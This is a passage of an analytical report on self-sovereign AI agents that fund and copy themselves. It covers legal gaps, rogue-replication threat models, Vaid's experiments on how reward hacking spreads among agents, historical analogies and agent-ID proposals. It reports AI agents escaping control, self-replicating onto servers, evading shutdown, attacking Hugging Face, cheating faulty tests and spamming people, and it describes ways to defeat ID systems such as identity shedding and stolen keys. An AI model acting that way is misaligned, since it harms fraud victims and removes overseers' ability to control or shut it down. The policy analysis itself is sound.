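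The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI before it does harm. Csernatoni and Pawlak find gaps in the Act and in the EU's 2026 Cybersecurity Package. The Act has no separate category for agents, and it exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. In their view, European rules also focus too much on developers and too little on the organisations that deploy agents. Certification relies on a product behaving the same way after approval as before, but an agent that passes a test may later behave less safely in another setting.

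For an agent with no operator, the most important gap concerns the services it depends on. Csernatoni and Pawlak want rules on who can get high-risk access to models, computing, payments and hosting, and on the legal authority for cutting off hostile users. Without an operator, no one can carry out the AI Act's duties for deployers. A power to cut off hosting could still be used, because the host is an ordinary company that can receive an order.

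### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

The American government has already tried to act against a program that had no owner, a "mixer" on the Ethereum blockchain called Tornado Cash. Users deposit a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, using a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change or stop the main pool contracts, which have run ever since.

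In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use the mixer. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Circle froze the USDC held at the listed addresses, but the contracts kept working for anyone willing to ignore the sanctions.

Six users sued with financial support from Coinbase. A federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling on 26 November 2024. The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The appeals court reasoned that people can own something only if they can exclude others from it. Because nobody can stop anyone from using the unchangeable contracts, the court concluded that nobody owns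 them and they aren't property. It acknowledged that criminals' use of such software is a real problem, but said that updating the law was up to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025.

A Dutch court convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court rejected the argument that the software ran by itself, reasoning that it worked exactly as he and his colleagues had designed it. Pertsev appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries a sentence of up to five years. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors had stressed that Storm and his partners kept running and earning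 money from parts of the service after 2020, including the website that most customers used.

The Tornado Cash precedent is less useful to a self-sovereign agent. The pool contracts cannot change and anyone can use them, whereas an agent can change its own code and excludes others from its money by holding the only key to its wallet. A court could therefore accept that the wallet contains property, and stolen money in it would still belong to the victims. But the sanctions statute also requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property, and an agent is neither. If the agent had robbed only Americans and nobody knew who had launched it, the Treasury might be unable to identify any foreign interest.

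Courts convicted Storm and Pertsev even though they could not have stopped the pools, so people who launch agents they cannot stop could also face prosecution. Both men, however, were known by name and stayed involved in the service. Prosecutors would find it much harder to build a case against somebody who released an agent anonymously, kept no website and took no share of its income.

### Making the agent itself answerable

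If courts can't reach the people behind an agent, lawmakers could let people sue the agent itself. Legal personality doesn't require a mind, and companies have had it for centuries. Admiralty courts go further and let creditors sue a ship directly. The court can have the ship held in port until somebody pays, even if its owner is unknown or on the other side of the world.

Qu and colleagues make a practical case for treating self-sovereign agents similarly. Injunctions, audits and compensation need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. Limited legal personality would let people sue an agent, fine it, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it anything like human rights.

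Insurance would be more realistic than a bond for an agent with modest earnings. An agent with the $32 weekly surplus in the earlier example would need about 30 years to save for a $50,000 bond. Suppose it had a 1% chance each year of causing a $39,000 loss, the average loss in fraud complaints to the FBI. An insurer would need about $390 a year, or $7.50 a week, to cover the expected claims, plus its own costs and profit. The agent could afford that, but the insurer would have to estimate the risk for an agent that may rewrite its own code the next day.

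Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American company law might already provide a version of this. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company acts.
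3. The agreement says that the company will do whatever a particular computer system decides.
4. The person leaves, and the company has no members.

Under Bayern's scheme, the company would remain a legal person, able to own property, sign contracts and appear in court, while software made all its decisions. The model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. In a variant of the scheme, two companies each own the other, so neither lacks a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has objected that legislators never meant to allow companies without people, and that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes that way. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to AI, but these may not prevent the scheme, because the legal person in it is the company.

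A company of this kind would be easier to sue than to prosecute. American courts usually hold a company guilty of a crime because an employee or other human representative committed it on the company's behalf. A company with no people has nobody whose intent a court could attribute to it, so the gap in the CFAA would reappear.

The main objection to legal personality is that it would protect the people behind the agent. Suppose a developer launches an agent as a company, and the agent defrauds people of $100,000 and passes $80,000 to the developer. If only the company is liable, the victims can recover at most $20,000. Courts can sometimes disregard a company that exists to commit fraud, or recover money it has given away, but victims would have to pay lawyers to prove the fraud or the transfer. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually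 become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it would relieve manufacturers of responsibility, and by 2020 the Parliament had rejected legal personality for AI.

Qu and colleagues share this concern and propose that courts be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, and that people who materially enable or profit from its deployment remain liable, especially if they left out required protections. In the example, the developer would then owe the victims whatever the company couldn't pay.

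Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, raised a different danger in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He accepted that software could control a company and argued that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. A registered company would also let the agent trade and accumulate wealth under the company's name without revealing that no human was in charge. A bank or marketplace that now rejects an agent because it has no legal identity might accept its company as a customer. The agent could buy insurance and do lawful work through the company while keeping the proceeds of fraud in a separate wallet that no court knew about.

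## What many such agents would do to the internet, and whether the Wild West comparison holds

A single self-sovereign agent that supported itself through fraud would add one more fraudster to the many already online. People who warn of lawlessness are assuming thousands of such agents, so it matters what would limit their number.

### What would limit the population

Money would probably be the main limit. Suppose that all the self-sovereign agents on the internet together take in M dollars a week and that each copy costs c dollars a week to run. Hosts remove each copy at an average rate of μ a week, and every replacement costs k dollars. The population, N, stops growing when spending catches up with income:

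N = M / (c + μk)

If the agents take in $1 million a week and each copy costs $168 a week to run ($1 an hour), their income can support about 5,950 copies without takedowns. If hosts remove each copy once a week on average and a replacement costs $100, the number falls to about 3,730. Takedowns in this formula are an added expense, so they shrink the population without ending it. But if copies are removed faster than new ones can start, the population dies out however much it earns.

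Halving the price of compute would double the first figure to about 11,900, provided that total income stayed the same. Income from lawful work might fall, because agents with lower costs can undercut one another until they again earn only enough to keep running. Cheaper compute wouldn't reduce the amount fraud takes from each victim. It could therefore increase both the number of agents and the share of them that commit crimes.

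Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that the cost of compute is the only limit the technology itself places on replication, and that people will have to devise most other limits. He can imagine a future with few such agents and one in which they spread "at unimaginably vast scale and speed".

### A population that had to earn its living

iLands, a platform on which people create AI agents that must pay for their own computing, is the nearest thing so far to a trial population. Ernie Smith (2026), who heard from at least six of its agents in two days, reposted a statement by the founder, Kaixin Tang. In September the platform had more than 27,000 agents, and each spent about 230 of the platform's tokens a day. A thousand tokens stood for about $1 of compute, so an average agent cost 23 cents a day.

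Only 173 agents, or 0.6%, had run out of money and gone dormant, but new agents started with $3 to $10, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average spending rate, and the company was covering much of the real cost. Agents that tried to earn money often struggled. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* describes one called Wren, which offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. On 29 September, Wren recorded that it had five days of resources left and had earned nothing. Another agent had spent two weeks trying to make its first $20. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* features some that did better, including one that emailed a philosopher and got a paid commission, but the company chose those examples.

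Some of the harm fell on people outside the platform. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents that did useless tasks and then begged for money. At 23 cents a day, one $75 commission would keep an agent running for almost 11 months, so it can annoy thousands of people to find one customer and still cover its costs. Smith says the emails did not comply with CAN-SPAM, the American law on commercial email. Agents looking for honest work could therefore break the law on a large scale even if none of them tried fraud.

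The company counted more than 89,000 agents by early October, according to Dagens PS, while its website listed 77,508 active ones on 23 October. The two figures may measure different things, so they don't establish a decline. They are also weak evidence of how fast self-sovereign agents would multiply, because human users created these agents and iLands can switch them off.

Sigil Wen's Automaton, announced in February 2026, would let AI agents copy themselves. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an agent that makes a profit can use it to create a copy and fund the copy's wallet, and an agent whose wallet reaches zero stops running. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, reportedly worried that this would give AI something like a survival instinct. Even without such an instinct, these rules would favour whichever agents made the most money,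 by whatever means.

Bot activity on website login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm DataDome reported in Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command*. DataDome also tested more than 20,000 websites and found that 65% had some system for detecting or blocking AI agents. Many of the bots presumably work for people who want a restaurant table or a cheap flight, and stricter checks will inconvenience those people too.

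### Forecasts of a much larger population

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, was an early attempt to work out how far such a population could grow. It sets out three steps. An AI developer releases, sells or loses control of a capable model. Agents running on the model make money and use it to get compute. They then avoid shutdown, for example by spreading across many small, hidden groups of processors. METR found no decisive barrier to this and considered populations of thousands or even millions of copies.

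METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email compromise, the fraud that redirects company payments, would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Five per cent of the $3 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2025 is $150 million, though many victims don't report their losses. A yearly income of $150 million would keep about 17,000 copies running at $1 an hour each, but only 330 to 520 copies of a trillion-parameter model at $33 to $52 an hour each. This kind of fraud usually pays by bank transfer, so METR's example is generous for agents without bank accounts.

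Events since 2024 have supported some steps more than others. Companies regularly release capable open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of agents in 2026, although the agents' weights stayed where they were. Air and colleagues have shown that models can copy themselves onto badly protected servers. Income is still the weakest step. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and no one has reported agents earning close to $150 million.

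Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much more alarming forecast in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Amodei, 2026). He starts from the agents that attacked Hugging Face and imagines a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. Such a swarm would not need to earn money if it could steal the computing power it ran on.

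Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested it. He is right that agents are improving quickly. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks three to eight times as long by the forecast period. It is much less clear how such agents would come to control the internet, and Amodei does not explain the steps.

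Security specialists objected to that omission. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots without showing how they would come about. Numa Dhamani of iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so taking over all of it at once would be nearly impossible and very expensive. She would rather ask what "take over" means in practice.

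Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that a swarm of agents is easier to restrain than a traditional botnet because it needs a model and has to pay for compute.

The cost of compute would limit agents less if they stole it. Criminals already run AI models on hacked cloud accounts, though a victim would probably notice a bill that rose by $100,000 in a day. An AI botnet also wouldn't need a model on every machine. A few well-equipped servers could direct a very large number of hijacked cameras and routers, and the cost of compute would then limit the number of servers running models more than the size of the botnet.

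According to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said he would take the danger more seriously if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. The tests by Air and colleagues had provided that evidence in May. He argued more convincingly that the smartest models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs only about 13 high-end processors, far fewer than a data centre holds, but few organisations have even that many unguarded.

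In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, described a possible way around this. An agent could run on a cloud company's hardware, either by paying for it or by hiding its use from whoever was paying. One agent could plausibly escape this way, but that doesn't answer Thickstun's doubt about whether there is enough suitable hardware for a swarm.

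### Whether a few agents would be enough

A swarm could do a great deal of damage without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike had that kind of effect in July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use, and grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

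The number of agents needed for a successful attack depends on how hard the target is to breach. Suppose an attempt to break into a major software provider has a one in 10,000 chance of success and each agent makes one attempt a week. A thousand agents would succeed about once every ten weeks, and five agents about once in 38 years. If those five could succeed once in 100 attempts, they would break in about once every 20 weeks. So a few agents could matter if they were exceptionally capable, and for this kind of attack the skill of the best agents matters much more than the number of ordinary ones.

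An agent that wants steady revenue would have little reason to cause such an outage, though, because it needs the internet to make money. It might threaten an outage to extract a ransom, or cause one by mistake. Fraud suits it better, but the damage from fraud grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and five fraudulent agents would make no visible difference to the FBI's figures.

Perhaps the best reason to worry about even a few self-sovereign agents is that they might multiply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that an organisation deploying agents can cap how many copies they make and how much they spend, but that once a population is loose, nobody has the authority to shut down all of it.

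### Whether agents would learn crime from one another

Copies of an agent might share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards. If one agent succeeded at a fraud, the others could then follow its example.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how a milder kind of misconduct spreads. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

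When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read one another's work and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network had one agent set up to cheat in every round and 64 that always submitted honest work. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the others that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

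The result depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These experiments can't predict how many agents would commit crimes. No one lost anything in them, and a model that will fake a test result may still refuse to commit fraud. Copying was also easy because the record contained working code, and an agent attempting fraud would need more than that.

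Vaid's results do suggest how crime might spread among agents that were willing to commit it. Money arriving in a self-sovereign agent's wallet would show that a method works, much as the "accepted" label does. Seeing honest agents fail might also contribute. In Vaid's experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they could see six honest but unsuccessful teammates, while none did when the record was empty. If lawful agents kept going bankrupt, the survivors would see many such failures.

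Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. A fraud can make money within minutes, and any police warning is likely to come much later.

Starting afresh also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. A copy that starts on a new server with only brief notes may therefore cheat less than the original, unless the notes include instructions for the fraud.

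A large population of agents could also cause harm even if none of them misbehaved. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional internet outage in July 2028. Companies' agents respond by renting servers elsewhere, other cloud firms' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, and power utilities' agents impose blackouts when electricity demand jumps. Every agent does what its owner wanted. People can end the crisis by closing the markets and sending in their IT teams because somebody is in charge of each system. Self-sovereign agents would have nobody in charge, so a similar crisis could be harder to stop.

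### Who calls it the Wild West

The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, from August 2026, makes the Wild West comparison at length. The leading AI companies are the frontiersmen, and the settlers are businesses that might use AI agents but stay away because the agents are unreliable and sometimes dangerous. The column cites Alan Greenspan's admiration for barbed wire, which made settlers more productive by letting them protect their property, and presents security software as the modern equivalent. The Economist reports that even AI executives want the American government to act as sheriff, while the government is keeping its latest framework on AI safety secret.

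In the newspaper opinion piece *Bots vs Internet vs AI agent murders vs credible functionality*, Wallis (2026) uses the phrase more simply, demanding an end to "the AI version of the Wild West" and to cybercrime.

The Economist is mainly writing about agents that have owners. A business can buy a fence to limit where its own agents go. A self-sovereign agent has no owner to buy one, so its potential victims would have to put up fences around themselves.

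### How wild the West was

Historians disagree about how lawless the American West was. In *An American Experiment in Anarcho-Capitalism* (1979), the economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill argued that private organisations kept fairly good order where the government was weak or absent. Settlers who arrived before the official land surveys formed clubs to register claims and settle disputes over them. Miners agreed on the size of a claim and tried thieves themselves, cattlemen's associations protected herds, and wagon trains wrote their own constitutions before setting out. Anderson and Hill concluded that people can protect property and resolve conflicts without a state monopoly on force.

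Robert Dykstra's *The Cattle Towns* (1968) counted 45 killings between 1870 and 1885 in five Kansas towns famous for gunfights, including Dodge City and Abilene. That is an average of about 1.5 per town in each cattle-trading season. The count is good evidence against the legend of a violent West but weaker evidence that private order kept the peace, because the towns employed marshals and restricted the carrying of guns. Local businessmen wanted the cowboys' money but knew that a violent reputation would put off settlers and investors.

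The historian Randolph Roth replied that a small number of killings can still mean great danger in a small town. By Roth's calculation, Dodge City had at least 165 homicides a year for every 100,000 adults between 1876 and 1885. An adult who lived there for those ten years had at least a 1 in 61 chance of being killed. Dykstra objected that such rates mislead when the population is tiny, since one killing among 1,000 residents gives a rate of 100 per 100,000. Cowboys passing through could also kill or be killed without being counted as residents. These objections apply less to Roth's figures for larger areas. Even in Oregon, which had the lowest rate Roth reported for the West, at least 30 of every 100,000 adults died by homicide each year between 1850 and 1865.

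The same problem of counts and rates arises with AI agents. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents since 2022, which, like Dykstra's 45 killings, seems too few for such a bad reputation. The list must be incomplete, since OpenAI alone told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The rate also depends on which agents are counted. Thirty incidents among the millions of agents in use would be almost nothing, yet nearly all the agents then active on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. An average for all agents would hide the high rate in that group, much as a national homicide rate would have hidden Dodge City's.

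### Where the comparison works and where it fails

Fewer than one in a hundred reported online crimes leads to an arrest, and private companies fill much of the gap in policing. The Economist reports that the share prices of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the two largest cybersecurity firms, roughly doubled in about the first seven months of 2026, and that buyers completed more than $70 billion of large cybersecurity deals within a year.

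Volunteers also hunt for agents. According to Dagens PS, one group traced more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from Amap, a Chinese map service, to agents running on Tencent's cloud. The group planted a tip about a free AI service in its preliminary report, and the agents wrote to a mailbox the volunteers controlled. Tencent's AI unit then confirmed that the activity came from a test of an outside model. This detective work was useful and much gentler than frontier vigilantism, such as that of San Francisco's Committee of Vigilance, which hanged four men in 1851.

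Private order mainly serves the people who pay for it. In 1892 a group of large ranchers in Wyoming hired gunmen to deal with people they accused of stealing cattle. The gunmen killed two men before the army stepped in, and no court convicted anyone. Online, the more likely problem is that those who can't pay are neglected. Gulf News reports that a company such as Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may take years to patch their software.

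The Wild West comparison is weakest for the outlaws. Jailing a train robber left one fewer at large, but an agent cannot be jailed, and stopping one copy may leave dozens of others running. Frontier towns also became safer as they gained families, courts and businesses with something to lose. More agents would not bring more jurors or taxpayers, although agents with regular lawful customers might benefit somewhat from order.

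Most Americans could also avoid Dodge City because they lived far from it, but distance gives no protection from an agent, which can reach almost anyone with an email address from any server. Native Americans already lived in the West, and for them much of the danger came from settlers and the army. Billions of people likewise already have savings and private records on the internet. If the agents have a counterpart in the West, it is closer to the settlers and the army than to the outlaws.

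### Pirates and invasive species

Piracy fits the international side of the problem better than the Wild West does. Pirates move between jurisdictions, and they need places that tolerate them and somewhere to sell what they steal. Agents would similarly need hosts and cryptocurrency exchanges that make few checks on their customers. The comparison suggests protecting the targets and denying agents access to those services. The decline of Somali piracy is an encouraging precedent. The International Maritime Bureau recorded 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013, after navies increased patrols, ships adopted better precautions and many owners hired armed guards. Somalia still had a weak government, so the decline did not depend on first establishing order there.

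International law lets any country seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try its crew. That power would help less against an agent, because every server is in some country's territory and the agent has no crew to try. Pirates also stopped partly because they feared being shot or imprisoned.

Ball prefers to compare the agents to a new species arriving in an ecosystem, which can do damage without criminal intent. The species spreads until it runs out of food or something kills it faster than it breeds, which is close to what the formula for N describes. The usual advice is to find a new species early and remove every member while there are few, or contain it if that fails.

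Both outcomes have happened. Coypu, large South American rodents, escaped from British fur farms in the 1930s, and a trapping campaign that began in 1981 eliminated them by 1989. In 1935 Australian officials imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 of their young in Queensland to eat beetles that damaged sugar cane. The beetles survived, and Australia now has around 200 million cane toads.

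Ball also uses ecology to make a more hopeful point. Trees produce oxygen without anyone paying them, and self-sovereign agents might likewise do useful work very cheaply because it keeps them running. Others would live as predators or parasites, and Ball thinks human institutions will determine which kind is more common. The comparison with ecology fails when people try to control the agents, because an agent, unlike a toad, might learn what its pursuers intend, change its methods within hours and tell its copies.

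| Comparison | What it predicts | What it recommends | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild West | Disorder until residents and businesses organise | Private protection now, public law later | Outlaws could not copy themselves |
| Piracy | Crime based in tolerant places | Protect targets, close safe havens, cooperate across borders | Pirates could be captured and punished |
| Invasive species | Growth until money or removals limit it | Remove every copy early, then contain the rest | Species do not plan around controls |

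The comparison officials chose would affect what they did first. If investigators found ten copies of a self-sovereign agent that was copying itself 10% faster than hosts removed the copies, it would have a 61% chance of surviving without further action. Officials who thought of the Wild West might leave businesses to buy better security, those who thought of pirates might begin negotiations with the countries hosting the servers, and those who thought of cane toads would try to remove all ten copies that week.

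## Proposals for bringing such agents under law

Officials who tried to remove every copy of a self-sovereign agent, whether or not it had broken the law, would in effect be enforcing a ban. Dean Ball expects politicians to want a ban as soon as they understand what such agents are, and he thinks banning them would mostly be a mistake. In Hyperdimensional, he argues for cracking down on rogue agents and letting law-abiding ones work under an identity system.

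### Whether to ban them

The case for banning self-sovereign agents is that nobody is accountable for them. An agent that starts out lawful and later commits crimes might have fifty copies before anyone complains. Under a ban, a host could remove any agent it found to have no operator, without first establishing that the agent had defrauded someone. The public would lose little, because agents with operators can sell the same services, such as translation and website repair.

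Voters also seem to prefer AI that people control. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans. Another 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights. The poll did not ask about self-sovereign agents, which most respondents had probably never heard of.

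Ball objects that a ban would shut harmless agents out of lawful work and so push them into crime. He compares it to the War on Drugs, which he says worsened the problems of the drug trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more general argument from game theory. They argue that, as things stand, humans and powerful AIs would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be harmful. They think letting AIs make contracts and hold property would reduce this danger, because an AI that can trade has something to lose from a fight. The argument is weaker for an agent that cheats a stranger once and disappears, because it has no continuing relationship to protect.

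The drug comparison has a weakness too. People kept buying illegal drugs because they wanted them, but somebody who wants a translation doesn't care whether the translator has an operator. Banned agents would lose their customers to legal competitors, and many would go bankrupt. On iLands, the 173 agents that ran out of money went dormant, although they ran on a platform that the company controlled. The comparison is stronger on enforcement, because a ban does little to agents already breaking the law and hiding. Qu and colleagues similarly say that control by governments and cloud companies affects "prevalence, not existence".

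Suppose there are 1,000 self-sovereign agents, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are criminal. A ban that removed half the criminals would still increase crime if more than 50 of the lawful agents, or one in 18, turned to crime and survived. If weak enforcement removed only ten criminals, the threshold would fall to one in 90.

Nobody has measured either number. Researchers could estimate the second by giving agents a wallet in a closed test market, barring some of them from lawful work, and counting how many stop, ask for money or steal. The results would probably vary a lot between models. The first number depends on how well hosts and police can find agents that hide, which an identity system would also have to do.

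### How an agent ID would work

A business that receives a request from an agent has to decide whether to trust it, and CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) describes trust as the core challenge. Today's logs are of little help in that decision. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* warned of a "traceability crisis", because logging practices rely on the assumption that an identifiable human is carrying out each action.

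*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution in three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person. Certification provides claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent, and the identity and certification information can be attached to it.

A working example is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026 with eleven organisations involved, including GoDaddy and Cloudflare. If a travel company wanted to register a booking agent, the process described in It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* would go like this:

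1. The company proves that it controls a web domain, such as example.com.
2. The agent gets certificates and a name under that domain. Each new version of the agent needs its own name.
3. The registration goes into a public log that anyone can read.
4. When the agent contacts an airline, the airline's system checks that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching secret key.
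5. The airline decides what the agent may do, since ANS covers only who it is.

A domain name may not lead to the person behind an agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a firmer link, which participants designed at a workshop in August. The agent registers with an independent registry, which records the person or company responsible for it and issues a pseudonymous identifier. A business dealing with the agent sees only this identifier, which works like a licence plate. The business might not check it when selling a cheap ticket, but before a large transfer it might ask the registry what the agent is authorised to do, which model it runs on and whom it acts for. If the agent causes harm, due process can compel disclosure of who is responsible. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start building this system with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

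Ball wants the system to include a further category for agents not connected to any human. Most other designs make no provision for them. Hadfield and colleagues' registry requires a responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would tie every registered AI system to at least one identified legal person and make registration a condition of economic participation. *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for American Innovation to the US standards agency NIST, would limit an agent's permissions to what a human has said they want. If enough businesses adopted rules like these, self-sovereign agents would face something close to a ban, even without legislation.

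ANS may be looser. It checks that the registrant controls a domain, so an agent that had bought one might be able to register itself. The airline would then learn the agent's name but not that it had no operator.

Under Ball's plan, an agent that committed crimes would be blacklisted, lawful businesses would refuse to deal with it, and its assets could be frozen. ANS could serve as the blacklist, because an agent whose registration had been revoked would fail a business's check. ANS has no control over the agent's wallet, so a stablecoin issuer or an exchange would have to freeze the assets. Ball does not say who would decide whether an agent was guilty or how a wrongly accused agent with no operator could appeal.

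Ball also considers blacklisting all self-sovereign agents that run on the same model as an offender. He argues that AI systems will soon do most of the work of designing their successors, and that such blacklisting would give them a reason to align those successors well. But suppose 10,000 such agents ran on one model and each had a one in 1,000 chance of committing a crime in a year. If one crime were enough to trigger the blacklisting, all 10,000 would lose their access after about five weeks on average. Ball accepts that the threshold would probably have to be much higher.

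### What could defeat the IDs

An agent can decline to show an ID without consequence unless the other side demands one. A service that deals only with agents could easily demand IDs, but a shop that also serves people and ordinary software would have to guess which visitors were agents, because ordinary programs have no IDs. Chan and colleagues consider the usual puzzles for telling humans from bots unreliable. They suggest attracting agents to a separate channel by letting them do more there. That might appeal to an agent buying plane tickets, but an agent running an investment fraud deals with people who read its messages and never think to check for an ID.

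Criminals could also steal IDs. An agent with a stolen key would pass all three of the airline's checks until somebody noticed the theft and revoked the registration. Criminals using AI agents have already stolen more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in 34 hours. Other agents could borrow an identity from a willing human, much as money launderers pay people for the use of their bank accounts. This might not look suspicious in a registry, since one person may have many agents; the average user of Moltbook, the social network for agents, had nearly 90.

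*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, "identity shedding", in which an agent restarts under a new name with the same skills and money but without its bad reputation. The paper proposes "soulbound" credentials, which an agent cannot transfer. These would stop an agent from selling a good name, but it could still abandon a bad one and apply as a newcomer. A registry would then have to recognise the agent by something it kept, such as its money. Hadfield and colleagues add that agents can split, merge and copy themselves, so a registry would have to record which agents came from which, for agents that exist for anything from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

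Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

IDs could also reduce people's anonymity. Ball says the system would require human users to have unique identifiers too. He would protect anonymous social media accounts but not anonymous access to large-scale computing, and he notes that a website could confirm that a user is human without learning who they are. Chan and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity, or even threatening to, could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

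Hadfield and colleagues' identifiers are "pairwise", meaning an agent shows a different one to each business. This stops businesses from combining their records to track a person, but it also hides patterns of crime. An agent that cheated 27 businesses would look like 27 different agents until the registry connected them. The registry would therefore have to hold the most sensitive information in the system, which would make it attractive to thieves and intrusive governments.

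### Refusing service at the chokepoints

An ID matters only if sellers insist on seeing it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues that compute, wallets and means of payment are all already on sale, so building a self-sovereign agent takes procurement rather than research. Earning a steady income is harder than this suggests, but the argument does identify the companies that could refuse to serve an agent. ITWeb adds that no regulation in force addresses agents that fund and copy themselves. Existing rules therefore affect them only through the checks that companies make on ordinary customers.

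Cloud hosting is the most obvious place to impose controls. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents could be required to provide ID and other information before renting AI chips, and Ball would ban anonymous accounts with access to large-scale computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A rule that covered only large customers, as Ball's might, would miss an agent that ran one small copy on a single rented processor. An agent could also get around such rules by using a person's account, finding a host in a country with weaker checks or renting from a decentralised network of individual owners.

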